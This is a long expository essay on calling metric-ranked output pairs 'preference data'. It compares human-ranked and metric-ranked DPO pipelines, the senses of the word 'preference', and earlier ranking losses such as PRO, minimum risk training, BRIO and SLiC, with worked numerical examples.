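# When automated metric rankings are called preference learning

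## How an automatic score becomes a pair of good and bad answers

Preference learning, now a standard stage in building language models, trains a model on comparisons. A person judges which of two outputs for the same input is better, and training pushes the model towards outputs like the better one. Many papers use the same name and training losses for a procedure in which no person compares the outputs. A program samples several outputs from the model, scores each against an answer already in the dataset, and labels the top scorer "preferred" and the bottom scorer "dispreferred". Since a formula picks the winner, it is unclear in what sense the model has learned from preferences.

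Turning metric scores into pairs of good and bad answers may add nothing, in which case this is ordinary supervised learning with an extra step. Or the comparison format may have an effect of its own, whether a person or a metric ranks the answers. Which is true depends on the details of the procedure, so this section starts with those.

### From many samples to one pair

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) fully describes a simple example from machine translation. The researchers wanted a seven-billion-parameter language model to translate better from Chinese into English. Their dataset paired each Chinese sentence with an English translation, which is the *known answer*, meaning the label or human-written output that comes with an input.

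1. They had the model translate each sentence 32 times. The model picks each word at random according to its own probabilities, so the translations vary.
2. They scored all 32 with BLEURT, a learned program that compares a translation with the known one and returns a number.
3. They kept the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring translation and set the other 30 aside.
4. They left near-ties out of the standard training set.
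5. They trained the model on the resulting pairs, about 16,000 of them, with direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that makes the winner more probable relative to the loser.

Here, BLEURT is a *fixed metric*, a scoring function that does not change during training. A fixed metric scores two outputs by comparing each with the known answer, and the two ranked outputs form a *metric-ranked pair*. The output with the higher score is the *chosen output*, and the one with the lower score is the *rejected output*.

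Other pipelines follow the same steps with different numbers of samples and different metrics. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation*, draw only two translations per input condition and rank them by the average of two automatic scores against the known translation. For arithmetic, the metric can be much cruder. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, sampled 30 solutions to each of several thousand grade-school word problems and gave a solution 1 if its final number matched the dataset's and 0 otherwise. With only two possible scores, there is no single best or worst solution, so they paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, using ten pairs per problem.

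Some metrics check only the last line of a solution. If that line passes, the whole solution, including the unchecked reasoning, becomes the chosen output. *Q-Reflector* (2026) uses a similar method to train a model that compares images from before and after an action in a graphical interface and gives a verdict with its reasons. *Q-Reflector* acknowledges that a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation.

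Under exact match, a tie means that every sample was right or every sample was wrong. Pang and colleagues dropped problems that the model never got wrong. For problems it never got right, they added the dataset's human-written solution to the pool of winners. Exact ties are rare under a finer metric. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which describes a pipeline for chest X-ray reports, lost 1.6 percent of its cases to ties under one metric and 0.04 percent under another. Near-ties are a bigger concern because a small gap may just be an error in the metric. *Improving LLMs for Machine Translation Using Synthetic Preference Data* (2025) therefore forms a pair only when the scores differ by more than 0.05, though its scorer works without a known answer.

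Chen and colleagues tested whether dropping near-ties matters. For each sentence, they took the two non-identical translations with the smallest difference in BLEURT score, labelled the higher-scoring one the winner, and added these pairs to the training set. Translation quality fell, and the model stayed closer to its starting point, which makes sense because a pair with no real winner gives it little to learn from.

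In the most extreme case, the known answer is itself part of the pair. *AudioLens* (2026), where a model sorts speech recordings into groups, calls its method preference learning even though the chosen output is always the correct grouping from the dataset. The rejected output is one of the model's own wrong groupings.

### The same pipeline with people in it

The version with human judges came first. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people read four outputs and picked the best. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine outputs at a time. The researchers trained on every comparison that a ranking implies, which is 6 for four outputs and 36 for nine.

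They used those comparisons to train a separate *reward model*, a network that predicts which output a labeler would prefer, and then trained the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed the reward model in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, in outline, is to sample two outputs per input, have people label which they prefer, and train the language model directly on those pairs.

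This pipeline differs from the translation pipeline only in how the outputs are ranked. Both sample outputs from a model, form pairs, and can feed those pairs to the same loss. In one, a person reads the outputs and reports a preference, while in the other, a formula measures each output against an answer that somebody wrote earlier for another purpose. The loss receives an input, a chosen output and a rejected output, with no record of how they were ranked. Chen and colleagues treat the two sources as interchangeable, writing that the clear pairs DPO needs can be supplied "either by human judges or by some trusted automatic metric".

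One reason not to treat a metric like a human labeler is that human labelers often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, so a second labeler would often have reversed the pair. BLEURT with fixed weights always ranks the same two translations in the same order. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are, because two reasonable annotators may disagree. Yet Pang and colleagues used labels from a mathematical dataset to build what they call preference pairs.

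Such work is also hard to place in surveys. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, put DPO among the methods that rely on subjective human judgments, and contrast these with training on rewards that a program can verify, such as a reward for a correct final answer. Training on metric-ranked pairs combines the DPO loss from the first group with the signal from the second.

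### What training changes

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Together, these probabilities define a distribution over outputs given an input. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* when they treat it as this distribution.

The probability of a full output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 has probability 0.10. Such products become tiny for long texts, so programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. The sum, called the *log-probability of the sequence*, is −0.69 − 0.69 − 0.92 = −2.30 in this example. Every extra token adds a number that is zero or below, so long outputs tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality. *Q-Reflector* uses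 the plain sum, while *AudioLens* divides it by the number of tokens.

*Supervised fine-tuning* is the simplest way to use a known answer. It raises the log-probability of a target output, token by token, and needs no second output for contrast. Most preference pipelines start from a model already trained this way. Rafailov and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the most straightforward approach to preference learning, which suggests how broadly the term is used.

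The *reference model* is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before training on the pairs. It serves as a fixed point from which to measure how far the policy has moved. In the usual formulation, training tries to maximise

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model)

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. It is the average, over outputs the policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero if the policy has not moved, and it grows as the policy favours outputs that are unlikely under the reference model. The constant β sets how strongly drift is penalised. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, from a course on the subject, explains that with a large β the policy barely moves, while with a small one it can move far from the reference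 model and over-optimise the score. Pang and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 1.0 and settled on 0.1.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for penalizing the policy when it moves away from the reference model. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The first reason applies to some fixed metrics more than others. A learned scorer such as BLEURT may well be less accurate on strange text, but a program that checks whether two numbers are equal stays just as accurate.

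### Four outputs, one pair

Suppose that an input has only four possible outputs, and let β be 0.5.

| Output | Metric score | Reference-model probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.20 | −1.61 |

The reference model's average score is 0.50. It produces the best output least often, which makes training worthwhile.

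With the drift penalty at this β, a modest shift toward A gives a higher objective than a complete one. A policy that always answers A has an average score of 0.90, but its KL term is 2.30, so the penalty is 1.15 and the objective is −0.25. The unchanged policy has an objective of 0.50. Moving half of D's probability to A, so that A has 0.20 and D has 0.10, raises the average score to 0.58 with a penalty of about 0.03, which gives an objective of 0.545.

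If sampling produces all four outputs, the metric-ranked pair is A over D. The chance of drawing both A and D is only about 17 percent with four samples but about 96 percent with 32, which is one reason to sample a lot. The pipeline passes the pair to the loss without the scores.

The size of the gap between the scores is lost first. A scored 0.8 higher than D, but if A had scored 0.61 and D 0.49, the pair would have been the same, and an ordinary DPO loss would have treated it the same way.

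The pair also omits B and C, which together account for 70 percent of the reference model's probability and so are what the model usually produces. They could swap scores, or both rise to 0.89, without changing the training data. Four scored outputs imply six comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues would have kept all six. The 32 translations in the first example imply 496 comparisons, of which the pipeline keeps one.

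Researchers disagree somewhat about how much it hurts to discard the outputs that score between the best and the worst. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines this for reward models. Drawing more samples makes the winner and the loser easier to tell apart, but it also narrows the range of comparisons until, in the limit, only the one between the best and the worst output is left. On synthetic data with many training pairs, choosing the winner from two samples beat choosing it from eight by as much as 10 percent. With few pairs, choosing from eight worked better, and on real chat data the advantage of choosing from two did not appear. So the middle-scoring outputs can matter, at least when there is plenty of data and the learner has to rank all outputs.

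Leaving out the scores can matter too, because the pair format treats 9 against 7 the same as 3 against 1. *AIR* (2025) compared pairs with similar gaps but different score levels and found that the high-scoring pairs trained better models, by 9.35 points overall. Some pipelines therefore filter pairs by absolute quality. *Improving Code-Switching ASR with Code-Mixing Guided Synthetic Speech* (2026) ranks artificial speech clips by a weighted sum of automatic scores and discards a pair if even the winner has an error rate above 20 percent. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, question the best-against-worst rule. They got better results by choosing pairs whose score gap was large relative to how much the two texts differed, on the theory that a model trained on pairs with many irrelevant differences learns irrelevant things.

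Discarding magnitudes can still help. *When Less Is More* (2025) shows that reducing graded comparisons to wins and losses can recover the true order of two items more reliably, because the grades carry noise as well as information. That argument suits human raters, whose grades are inconsistent, but it applies only partly to a fixed metric. BLEURT repeats any error it makes each time it scores the same translation, so reducing its scores to wins and losses removes the size of the error but can leave its direction unchanged.

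The pair A over D also leaves out the known answer, which was used to rank them. In the translation pipeline, the model trains on two of its own sentences and never on the translator's.

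## What makes a ranking a preference

Nobody in the translation pipeline judged one of the model's two sentences better than the other. Whether the pair still records a preference depends on what "preference" means. Researchers use the word in at least three senses, to mean an attitude that somebody holds, an order relation, or a data format.

### An attitude, an order, a format

In everyday speech, a preference belongs to someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences treats them as subjective comparative evaluations of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y", which includes an agent as well as the two options.

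Since nobody can look inside the agent, economists infer the attitude from choices and call the result a revealed preference. Machine learning took over the method. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, researchers who train models on human feedback usually assume that a person picks option c with a probability proportional to

exp(r × expected utility of c)

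where r stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. At r = 0 the choice is random, and as r grows the person almost always takes the option with the highest utility. The formula allows for mistakes, but it only makes sense if somebody values the options in the first place.

In the order sense, a preference need not belong to a person. This sense comes from a research field that was called preference learning well before anyone trained chatbots. In *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences* (2008), Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues explain in a footnote that they use "preference" "in a wide sense as a kind of order relation" rather than literally. For them, a ≻ b can mean that a person likes a more than b, but also that algorithm a outperforms algorithm b, event a is more probable than event b, or student a graduated before student b.

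Label ranking is the task of learning from examples how to order a fixed list of labels for each new input. The training data are statements such as "for this input, label a comes before label b". Ordinary classification data can be expressed in the same way. If a dataset labels a photo "cat" and the possible labels are cat, dog, horse and bird, the label implies cat ≻ dog, cat ≻ horse and cat ≻ bird, but leaves the order of the other three open. In general, one correct label out of k implies k − 1 preferences. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier write in *Preference Learning*, the introduction to a 2010 book on the field, that the label "implicitly defines" these preferences.

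In the field's notation, the input is the agent that prefers one label to another. This reads naturally when the input is a person and the labels are politicians in an election, as in an example from a shorter article by Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, but oddly when the input is a photo. The usage is still current. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) describes breaking label ranking into one binary classification problem for every pair of labels, which makes 45 problems for ten labels.

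Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, define a strict preference as a relation that is asymmetric (if x beats y, then y does not beat x) and negatively transitive (if x does not beat z and z does not beat y, then x does not beat y). Any fixed numerical score s yields such a relation when "x beats y" means s(x) > s(y). The relation is asymmetric because s(x) > s(y) rules out s(y) > s(x), and it is negatively transitive because s(x) ≤ s(z) and s(z) ≤ s(y) imply s(x) ≤ s(y). Ranking texts by BLEURT score therefore meets the definition, as does ranking them by how many times the letter e appears.

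The format sense requires even less. A DPO-style loss needs an input, a chosen output and a rejected output, and developers commonly call a collection of such triples preference data. The training would run even if someone assigned the labels "chosen" and "rejected" by tossing a coin.

### From a human choice to a numerical answer

When something other than a person ranks the outputs, the ranking can be a preference in one of these senses but not another. The six cases below are ordered roughly from the most direct human judgment to none.

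| What ranks the two outputs | What people supplied | Did a person compare the outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| A person choosing between two replies | The choice | Yes |
| A language model acting as judge | Scoring instructions | No |
| UTMOS, a predictor of speech quality | Ratings of other recordings | No |
| Word overlap with one human text | The text | No |
| A unit test | A requirement for the program | No |
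| An exact numerical answer | The number | No |

The judge model is already a less clear case than it looks. To train the openly available Japanese language models described in *LLM-jp-4*, Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026) sampled four replies to each prompt and had another model, gpt-oss-120b, score them for helpfulness from 1 to 10. They paired the highest-scoring reply with the lowest-scoring one if the top score was above 6 and the gap was at least 2. Prompts about safety had their own five-point scale. The researchers call the resulting pairs, about 155,000 for the smaller of their two models, preference data.

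The judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored each reply separately, and the pipeline then compared the scores. So even if a language model can hold attitudes, which is contested, the judge never expressed a preference between two replies. The researchers did have views about what makes a reply good, and they told the judge to consider usefulness, relevance, correctness, depth, creativity and specificity. But those views were about replies in general, and the judge applied them to each reply.

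UTMOS has a stronger link to people's attitudes because it predicts a mean opinion score, the average rating listeners give a recording. Li, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Generative Speech Enhancement with Perceptual Feedback*, used it to train a model that cleans up noisy speech. They sampled 32 versions of each clip and took the four with the highest predicted ratings as preferred outputs and the four with the lowest as rejected ones. These ratings predict listeners' attitudes, but they don't record a preference anyone expressed, since no listener heard the 32 versions. In a separate test, 20 volunteers compared clips from the model before and after training, and the trained model won 378 of 600 votes. Those votes are preferences in the everyday sense, but none of them were used in training.

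With word overlap, even the forecast disappears. Suppose that a translator wrote "The meeting was postponed until Friday", and a model offers two versions:

- "The meeting was postponed until Monday" shares five words with the translator's sentence.
- "They put the meeting off to Friday" shares three.

A simple count of shared words picks the version with the wrong day. If the translator had written "They put the meeting off until Friday", the counts would be three and six, and the other version would rank higher. The translator's meaning would be the same, and presumably so would their opinion of each output. The metric's ranking depends on how one person happened to phrase a sentence, so it is hard to see whose attitude it could record.

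A unit test, which runs a program and checks its result, reflects what a programmer wanted, such as a function that returns a sorted list. But the programmer expressed a requirement, which each program meets or fails regardless of how it compares with others. If two of four sampled programs pass, the test ranks four of the six possible pairs and ties the other two, even if one of the passing programs is unreadable. An exact numerical answer, such as 84 for 7 × 12, doesn't depend on anyone's wishes, although a teacher can choose to ask the question.

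So the attitude sense of preference applies weakly to the judge model, applies to UTMOS only as a prediction, and doesn't apply to word overlap. The order sense can fail for people, who may choose A over B, B over C and then C over A. No strict preference allows such a cycle, and a fixed metric can't produce one. Pipelines that discard near-ties are a small exception to this orderliness, because they can break negative transitivity. If a pair needs a gap of more than 0.05, an output that scores 0.56 beats one that scores 0.50, but neither wins or loses against one that scores 0.53. Benavoli and Azzimonti model the same thing in people, who often cannot tell close options apart.

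The format sense covers every row of the table and the coin toss. The only exceptions are cases with no rejected output, such as supervised fine-tuning on single targets, and cases where every sample ties.

### The case against the name

Someone who objects to calling metric-ranked pairs preference data can put the argument in three lines:

1. Preference data record somebody's comparative judgment.
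2. A fixed metric that scores outputs against a known answer records nobody's comparative judgment.
3. Therefore, the name "preference data" misdescribes metric-ranked pairs.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a defender of the name has to reject one of them.

Premise 1 is the obvious one to challenge, because it is false in the order sense. Years before DPO existed, Hüllermeier and colleagues wrote that they did not mean the word "preference" literally. In their usage, a metric-ranked pair is a preference because the metric puts one output before the other. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticize the field's misleading terms at length, but they accept suggestive language when authors properly qualify it. Stating in a footnote that the word is not meant literally seems to meet that condition.

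This is a good defence of the 2008 paper, but it works less well for current training pipelines, partly because the field of preference learning never settled on the wide sense. Benavoli and Azzimonti say the field's objective is to learn and predict human preferences, and they contrast it with classification, which Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier count as a special case of preference learning. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) uses both senses on the same page, first giving the field's purpose as "profiling user preferences" and then defining a label as preferred "by instance x".

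The defence also applies too widely. If a correct label already implies preferences, then every image classifier trained on correct labels learns from preferences, and so does a model trained on a translator's sentences. The term would no longer distinguish preference learning from supervised learning, and a researcher who reports that one beat the other would be comparing two kinds of preference learning.

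The field's own account of when its methods apply raises a further difficulty. Hüllermeier and colleagues note that preference learning "would reduce to a standard regression problem" if the training data gave the utility scores directly, but that such scores are rarely available. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2019), in *Advances in Machine Learning for the Behavioral Sciences*, explain that people often cannot put a precise value on an option but can usually say which of two is better. The psychologist Louis Thurstone built a theory of measurement on this in 1927. A metric, by contrast, produces the number first, and the pipeline then converts two numbers into a comparison.

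The conversion still has a purpose, because the researchers in the translation example wanted a model that translates, and regression would teach a model to predict BLEURT scores. Kliegr and colleagues also allow absolute scores as a form of preference information. But comparisons are usually collected because people cannot supply anything finer, and that reason does not apply to a metric.

A defender can instead dispute premise 2 and say that a good metric models people's judgments. In the pipeline with human labelers, the language model trains on a reward model's scores for outputs that no labeler has seen, and hardly anyone objects to saying that it learned from human preferences. UTMOS is also a network that predicts people's judgments, so by the same reasoning, a model trained with UTMOS learns from human preferences too.

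The parity argument seems right for UTMOS, but premise 2 does not apply to UTMOS, which needs no known answer. The argument also applies to a metric that uses a known answer if its makers fitted it to people's ratings. The question is then how well the metric predicts those ratings. The argument does not apply to word overlap, exact match or unit tests, because nobody fitted them to ratings.

Revealed preference can support treating a word-overlap ranking as a preference only with an added assumption about the translator. The translator chose the known answer from countless possible sentences, and researchers have applied the choice formula above to what people say and write. The choice may therefore reveal that the translator preferred the known answer to everything else, including both of the model's outputs. This explains why someone might call supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations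 a form of preference learning. But it puts the known answer above outputs A and B without ranking A against B. To rank them, one has to assume that the translator would like an output more the closer its wording came to the chosen sentence, and the example of the postponed meeting shows how that assumption can fail.

Some evidence suggests that people do not rank replies by how closely they resemble human writing in general. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models on human-written answers, then scored replies by the log ratio of their probability under the trained model to their probability under the original model. The score ranked the human reply above the machine reply in nearly all held-out pairs. However, it only weakly predicted which replies people had preferred in three existing datasets, and its accuracy fell to chance or below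 among replies of similar length. In one of those datasets, people had written all the replies as well as judged them.

This is evidence against the assumption that a text somebody wrote shows what that person would prefer to read. It doesn't directly test word overlap, because likeness to human writing is mostly a matter of style, while closeness to a correct translation depends a lot on meaning.

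Other things being equal, everyone surely prefers a correct answer to a wrong one, and this is the remaining defence for calling rankings from exact answers and unit tests preferences. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn against conflating judgments under a single norm with preferences all things considered. A student might well choose a clear solution with a slip in its last line over a correct one that is impossible to follow. An exact-match check ranks the two solutions only by correctness, though no one has judged that correctness alone should decide between them.

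Premise 2 therefore holds for the simpler metrics, and the argument succeeds against anyone who uses "preference" in its everyday sense. It does not show that these papers misuse a technical term, because "preference" also has a technical sense that fits. The better complaint is that the papers use the word in one sense when describing the method and in another when making claims about it.

Lipton and Steinhardt distinguish several ways that happens. A suggestive definition gives an everyday word a technical meaning, bringing in connotations that nobody has argued for. Overloading stretches a term that already had a precise meaning. Their example is "deconvolution", which entered deep learning in a paper about reversing a convolution and then spread to networks that do something else. Both have happened to "preference". Label ranking gave it a wide technical meaning, and later the name of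 a loss designed for human choices spread to any pairs the loss would accept. It is probably now what they call a suitcase word, one with several meanings, so two papers can seem to discuss the same thing when they don't.

When metric rankings are called preferences, readers may accept a claim about people without evidence for it. Li and colleagues describe their speech model as "explicitly aligned with human auditory preferences", and readers can check that claim against the judgments of the 20 listeners they asked. If a model were trained on rankings from an automated metric, the same description would have no human judgments to support it.

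### When people have no preference to report

So far, we have treated a person's choice between two replies as the clear case of a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) challenge that in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the pipeline with human labelers and a reward model. They argue that researchers have put great effort into combining people's answers and little into asking whether the answers express preferences at all.

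Their starting point is sixty years of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave essentially unrelated answers. They had no opinion and supplied one because somebody asked. Psychologists later found that people often construct a preference on the spot, so that the same person may choose A over B and yet give B the higher rating. Ghafouri and colleagues sort the answers of annotators into four types:

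- non-attitudes, where the annotator has no view and clicks anyway;
- constructed preferences, which depend on whatever came to mind at the time;
- measurement artifacts, as when one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting;
- genuine preferences, which tend to stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings.

They then looked for inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some close verdicts would flip no matter which annotators were removed, so inconsistency may not explain all the reversals. They accept that many comparisons are fine, particularly when one reply is clearly better, but they are concerned about questions of values, such as whether a reply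 is politically neutral.

If they are right, premise 1 of the argument against the name claims too much for human data. When an annotator with no opinion clicks, the result is a correctly formatted triple that records no attitude. That makes "preference data" a doubtful name for some human datasets, but no better a name for metric-ranked pairs. Survey researchers can ask the annotator again, reword the question or offer a "don't know" button, because the annotator may have an attitude to find. Running BLEURT again only returns the same number. BLEURT would therefore pass a test of stability over time better than any person, so such tests can separate real from spurious preferences in people but can't show whether something has preferences at all.

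Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the more basic objection that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, relies too heavily on preferences, even when these are real and stable. They criticise what they call the preferentist approach, which they divide into four theses: people act, roughly, to satisfy their preferences; a rational agent maximises expected utility; an AI system that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences; and a system that serves many should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. They argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that a bare ranking leaves those reasons out. They would rather align a system with standards suited to its role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. For a system with a narrow task, that means criteria specific to the task.

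On this view, a pair ranked by a metric may be worth training on even though it doesn't record a preference. A unit test is a crude example of a task-specific criterion, and for a program that sorts lists it is arguably a better guide than asking people which of two programs they like. But somebody chose that standard, and other people can read it, dispute it and rewrite it. Calling the test's results preferences makes that choice harder to notice.

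## Ranking losses that used known answers before DPO

Researchers trained models on metric-ranked outputs for more than a decade before DPO, and they mostly called it tuning, risk minimisation, contrastive learning or calibration. The mathematics therefore doesn't require the word "preference". One line of this work later replaced its metric with human judgments and kept its loss, which makes it a fairly clean test of what "preference" refers to.

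### Translations ranked by BLEU

Most machine translation systems in 2011 were non-neural. They scored each candidate translation by a weighted sum of features, which were numbers describing the candidate, and tuning a system meant finding good weights. *Tuning as Ranking* (Hopkins and May, 2011) proposed choosing weights that put candidates in the same order as BLEU, a metric that counts the short word sequences a translation shares with known translations.

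Their worked example uses the French sentence "il ne va pas". The candidate "he goes not" has features (2, 4) and a metric score of 0.28, and "she not go" has features (6, 1) and a score of 0.12. Subtracting the second candidate's features from the first's gives (−4, 3), which they label positive because the higher-scoring translation came first. The reverse subtraction gives (4, −3), which they label negative. They then train an off-the-shelf binary classifier on thousands of these labelled differences and use the weights it learns in the translation system.

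This is ordinary supervised learning. A standard classifier takes a pair as input and learns to predict which member scored higher, which is given by the label.

The procedure for choosing pairs also looks familiar. For each sentence, Hopkins and May drew 5,000 pairs at random, dropped those with a score gap below 0.05, and kept the 50 with the largest gaps. They explained in a footnote that they wanted a system in which "good translations are preferred to bad translations" and were not trying to separate small differences. "Preferred" here describes how the finished system should behave, and the method uses no one's judgment of the two translations. Across twelve combinations of system, language pair and feature set, it performed about as well as the two leading tuning methods or better.

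### Minimising expected risk

Another approach trains on the scores themselves instead of pairs. It assigns each output a loss, such as 1 minus its BLEU score, and adjusts the model to lower the average loss of its outputs. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (2015) applied this to neural translation and traces it to work from 2003. Because no program can list every possible translation, the average covers a set of candidates, each weighted by its share of the set's total probability.

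In the four-output example from the first section, the scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and the average is 0.50. The push on each output's log-probability equals its probability times the difference between its score and the average:

- A gets 0.10 × 0.4 = +0.04.
- B gets 0.40 × 0.1 = +0.04.
- C gets 0.30 × 0 = 0.
- D gets 0.20 × (−0.4) = −0.08.

Training pushes B up as strongly as A, even though B is barely better than average, because the model produces B four times as often. Training on the metric-ranked pair A over D would not have used B.

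*Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) compared this loss with several others on the same German–English data. All the losses used candidates generated by the model and scored with BLEU. Ordinary supervised training reached 31.78 BLEU points, or 32.23 with label smoothing, a standard technique that makes a model less confident in its targets. Adding a loss on scored candidates raised the result to between 32.55 and 32.84, with the highest score coming from expected risk. Results varied by about 0.1 between runs, so the scored candidates clearly helped, but the choice of loss made little difference.

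One of these losses raises the probability of the best candidate relative to the total probability of all the candidates. With only two candidates, it becomes

−log σ(log P(better) − log P(worse))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Recommender systems have long used losses of this form. It is also the DPO loss with β set to 1 and the reference model removed, except that Edunov and colleagues divided each log-probability by the number of tokens. So the main ingredient of DPO was already in use on BLEU-ranked translations in 2017, under the name "sequence negative log likelihood".

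They also tried adding the known answer to the candidates, but this could destabilise training. The model learned to give low probability to nearly everything while keeping the known answer slightly more probable than the other candidates. This could also happen in pipelines like the one in *AudioLens*, where the known answer is always the chosen output, though a loss with a reference model may behave differently.

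*Beyond BLEU* (2019) kept the expected-risk loss but replaced BLEU with a score that measures similarity of meaning.

### BRIO and whole lists of summaries

A supervised model may give high probability to a known summary and still be bad at ranking the summaries it writes itself. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this on news articles in *BRIO*. They had the model BART write several summaries of each article and scored them with ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with the known summary. BART gave the highest-scoring summary a higher probability than the lowest-scoring one only 54.8 percent of the time, slightly better than chance.

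To fix this, they used a loss on the whole ranked list. For every two summaries, the better one must have a higher length-normalized log-probability, by a margin that grows with the number of places between them. If neighbours in the ranking must differ by at least 0.1, the first and fourth must differ by at least 0.3. After training, the model ranked the better summary higher 79.6 percent of the time, and the ROUGE-1 score of the summaries it wrote rose from 44.29 to 47.78.

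Liu and colleagues describe the method as "based on supervised learning" and contrast it with reinforcement learning. But it avoided a flaw that BART had learned from ordinary supervised training on the same known summaries. Some of those summaries contain the phrase "click here", left over from web links. BART used the phrase in 96 of its test summaries, while the model trained on rankings never used it. The researchers think this is because candidates with the phrase rarely scored well. A model trained to imitate the known summaries learns their flaws too, whereas the ranking rewards a flaw only where it raises the overlap with the known summary for that article.

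Ranking the summaries by BERTScore, a learned measure of similarity in meaning, again improved the model on both metrics. *BRIDO* (2025) also keeps the loss but changes the ranking to account for how similar the candidates are to one another, aiming to reduce invented content.

### SLiC and the hinge loss

Sequence likelihood calibration, or SLiC, reduces the list to pairs. Zhao, Khalman and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation*, start from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning, generate 15 candidates for each training input, and rank them by similarity to the known answer. They compute the similarity from the model's own internal representations of the two texts, though ROUGE worked equally well. Then they draw pairs at random from the ranked candidates and minimise

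max(0, margin − log P(better) + log P(worse))

This is called a *hinge loss*. The *margin* is the lead that the better output must have in log-probability.

For the ranking of A over D, A's log-probability is −2.30 and D's is −1.61. With a margin of 1, the loss is 1 + 2.30 − 1.61 = 1.69. Moving half of D's probability to A, as in the first section, gives A 0.20 and D 0.10 and reduces the loss to 0.31. The loss reaches zero when A is about 2.7 times as probable as D, because A's log-probability is then higher by 1.

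Once the gap exceeds the margin, the pair has no effect on training. The expression inside the brackets is negative, so the loss is zero and stays there when either probability changes slightly. If training on other examples later shrinks the gap below the margin, the pair affects training again. With a margin of zero, the pair would stop affecting training as soon as A was barely ahead. For their final models, Zhao and colleagues used a margin of 10, which means that the better output must be about 22,000 times as probable as the worse one. Because the probability of a text is a product over its tokens, two texts of 20 tokens each reach this ratio with an average factor of only 1.65 per token.

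They compared this loss with three others on four summarization datasets. The last column shows how much each loss improved the average ROUGE score over supervised fine-tuning alone.

| Loss | What it trains the model to do | Uses the size of the scores? | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise hinge | Put the better output ahead by a fixed margin | No | 4.27% |
| Margin | Put it ahead by an amount proportional to the score gap | Yes | 3.63% |
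| Listwise, as in BRIO | Put each output ahead of every lower one, by more the further apart they rank | No | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | Raise the average score, weighted by probability | Yes | 3.47% |

The margin loss keeps some information about the size of the score gap, which the pair format discards. With a multiplier of 1, A must lead D by 0.8, but a lead of 0.12 would be enough if A had scored 0.61 and D 0.49. The plain hinge treats the two cases alike and still did best, and the researchers conclude that relative order matters more than the similarity scores.

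That conclusion seems too strong for the evidence. The four gains are within a percentage point of each other, and in experiments by Edunov and colleagues, expected risk, which uses the scores, did slightly better than the margin losses. It is safer to conclude only that all of these losses modestly outperform supervised fine-tuning alone and that none reliably beats the others.

### The supervised term

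The hinge loss depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it doesn't prevent both from falling. If A's probability fell from 0.10 to 0.01 and D's from 0.20 to 0.003, the loss would be zero, although the model would now hardly ever produce A, the better output. In the four-output example, the lost probability would go to B and C. In a real language model, it could go to texts that nobody has sampled or scored, including nonsense.

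SLiC and BRIO therefore add a second term to the loss, usually the ordinary supervised one:

−λ × log P(known answer)

The constant λ sets the weight of this term, which keeps the model close to fluent text. The term also trains the model to imitate the known answer, which the translation pipeline used only to rank outputs.

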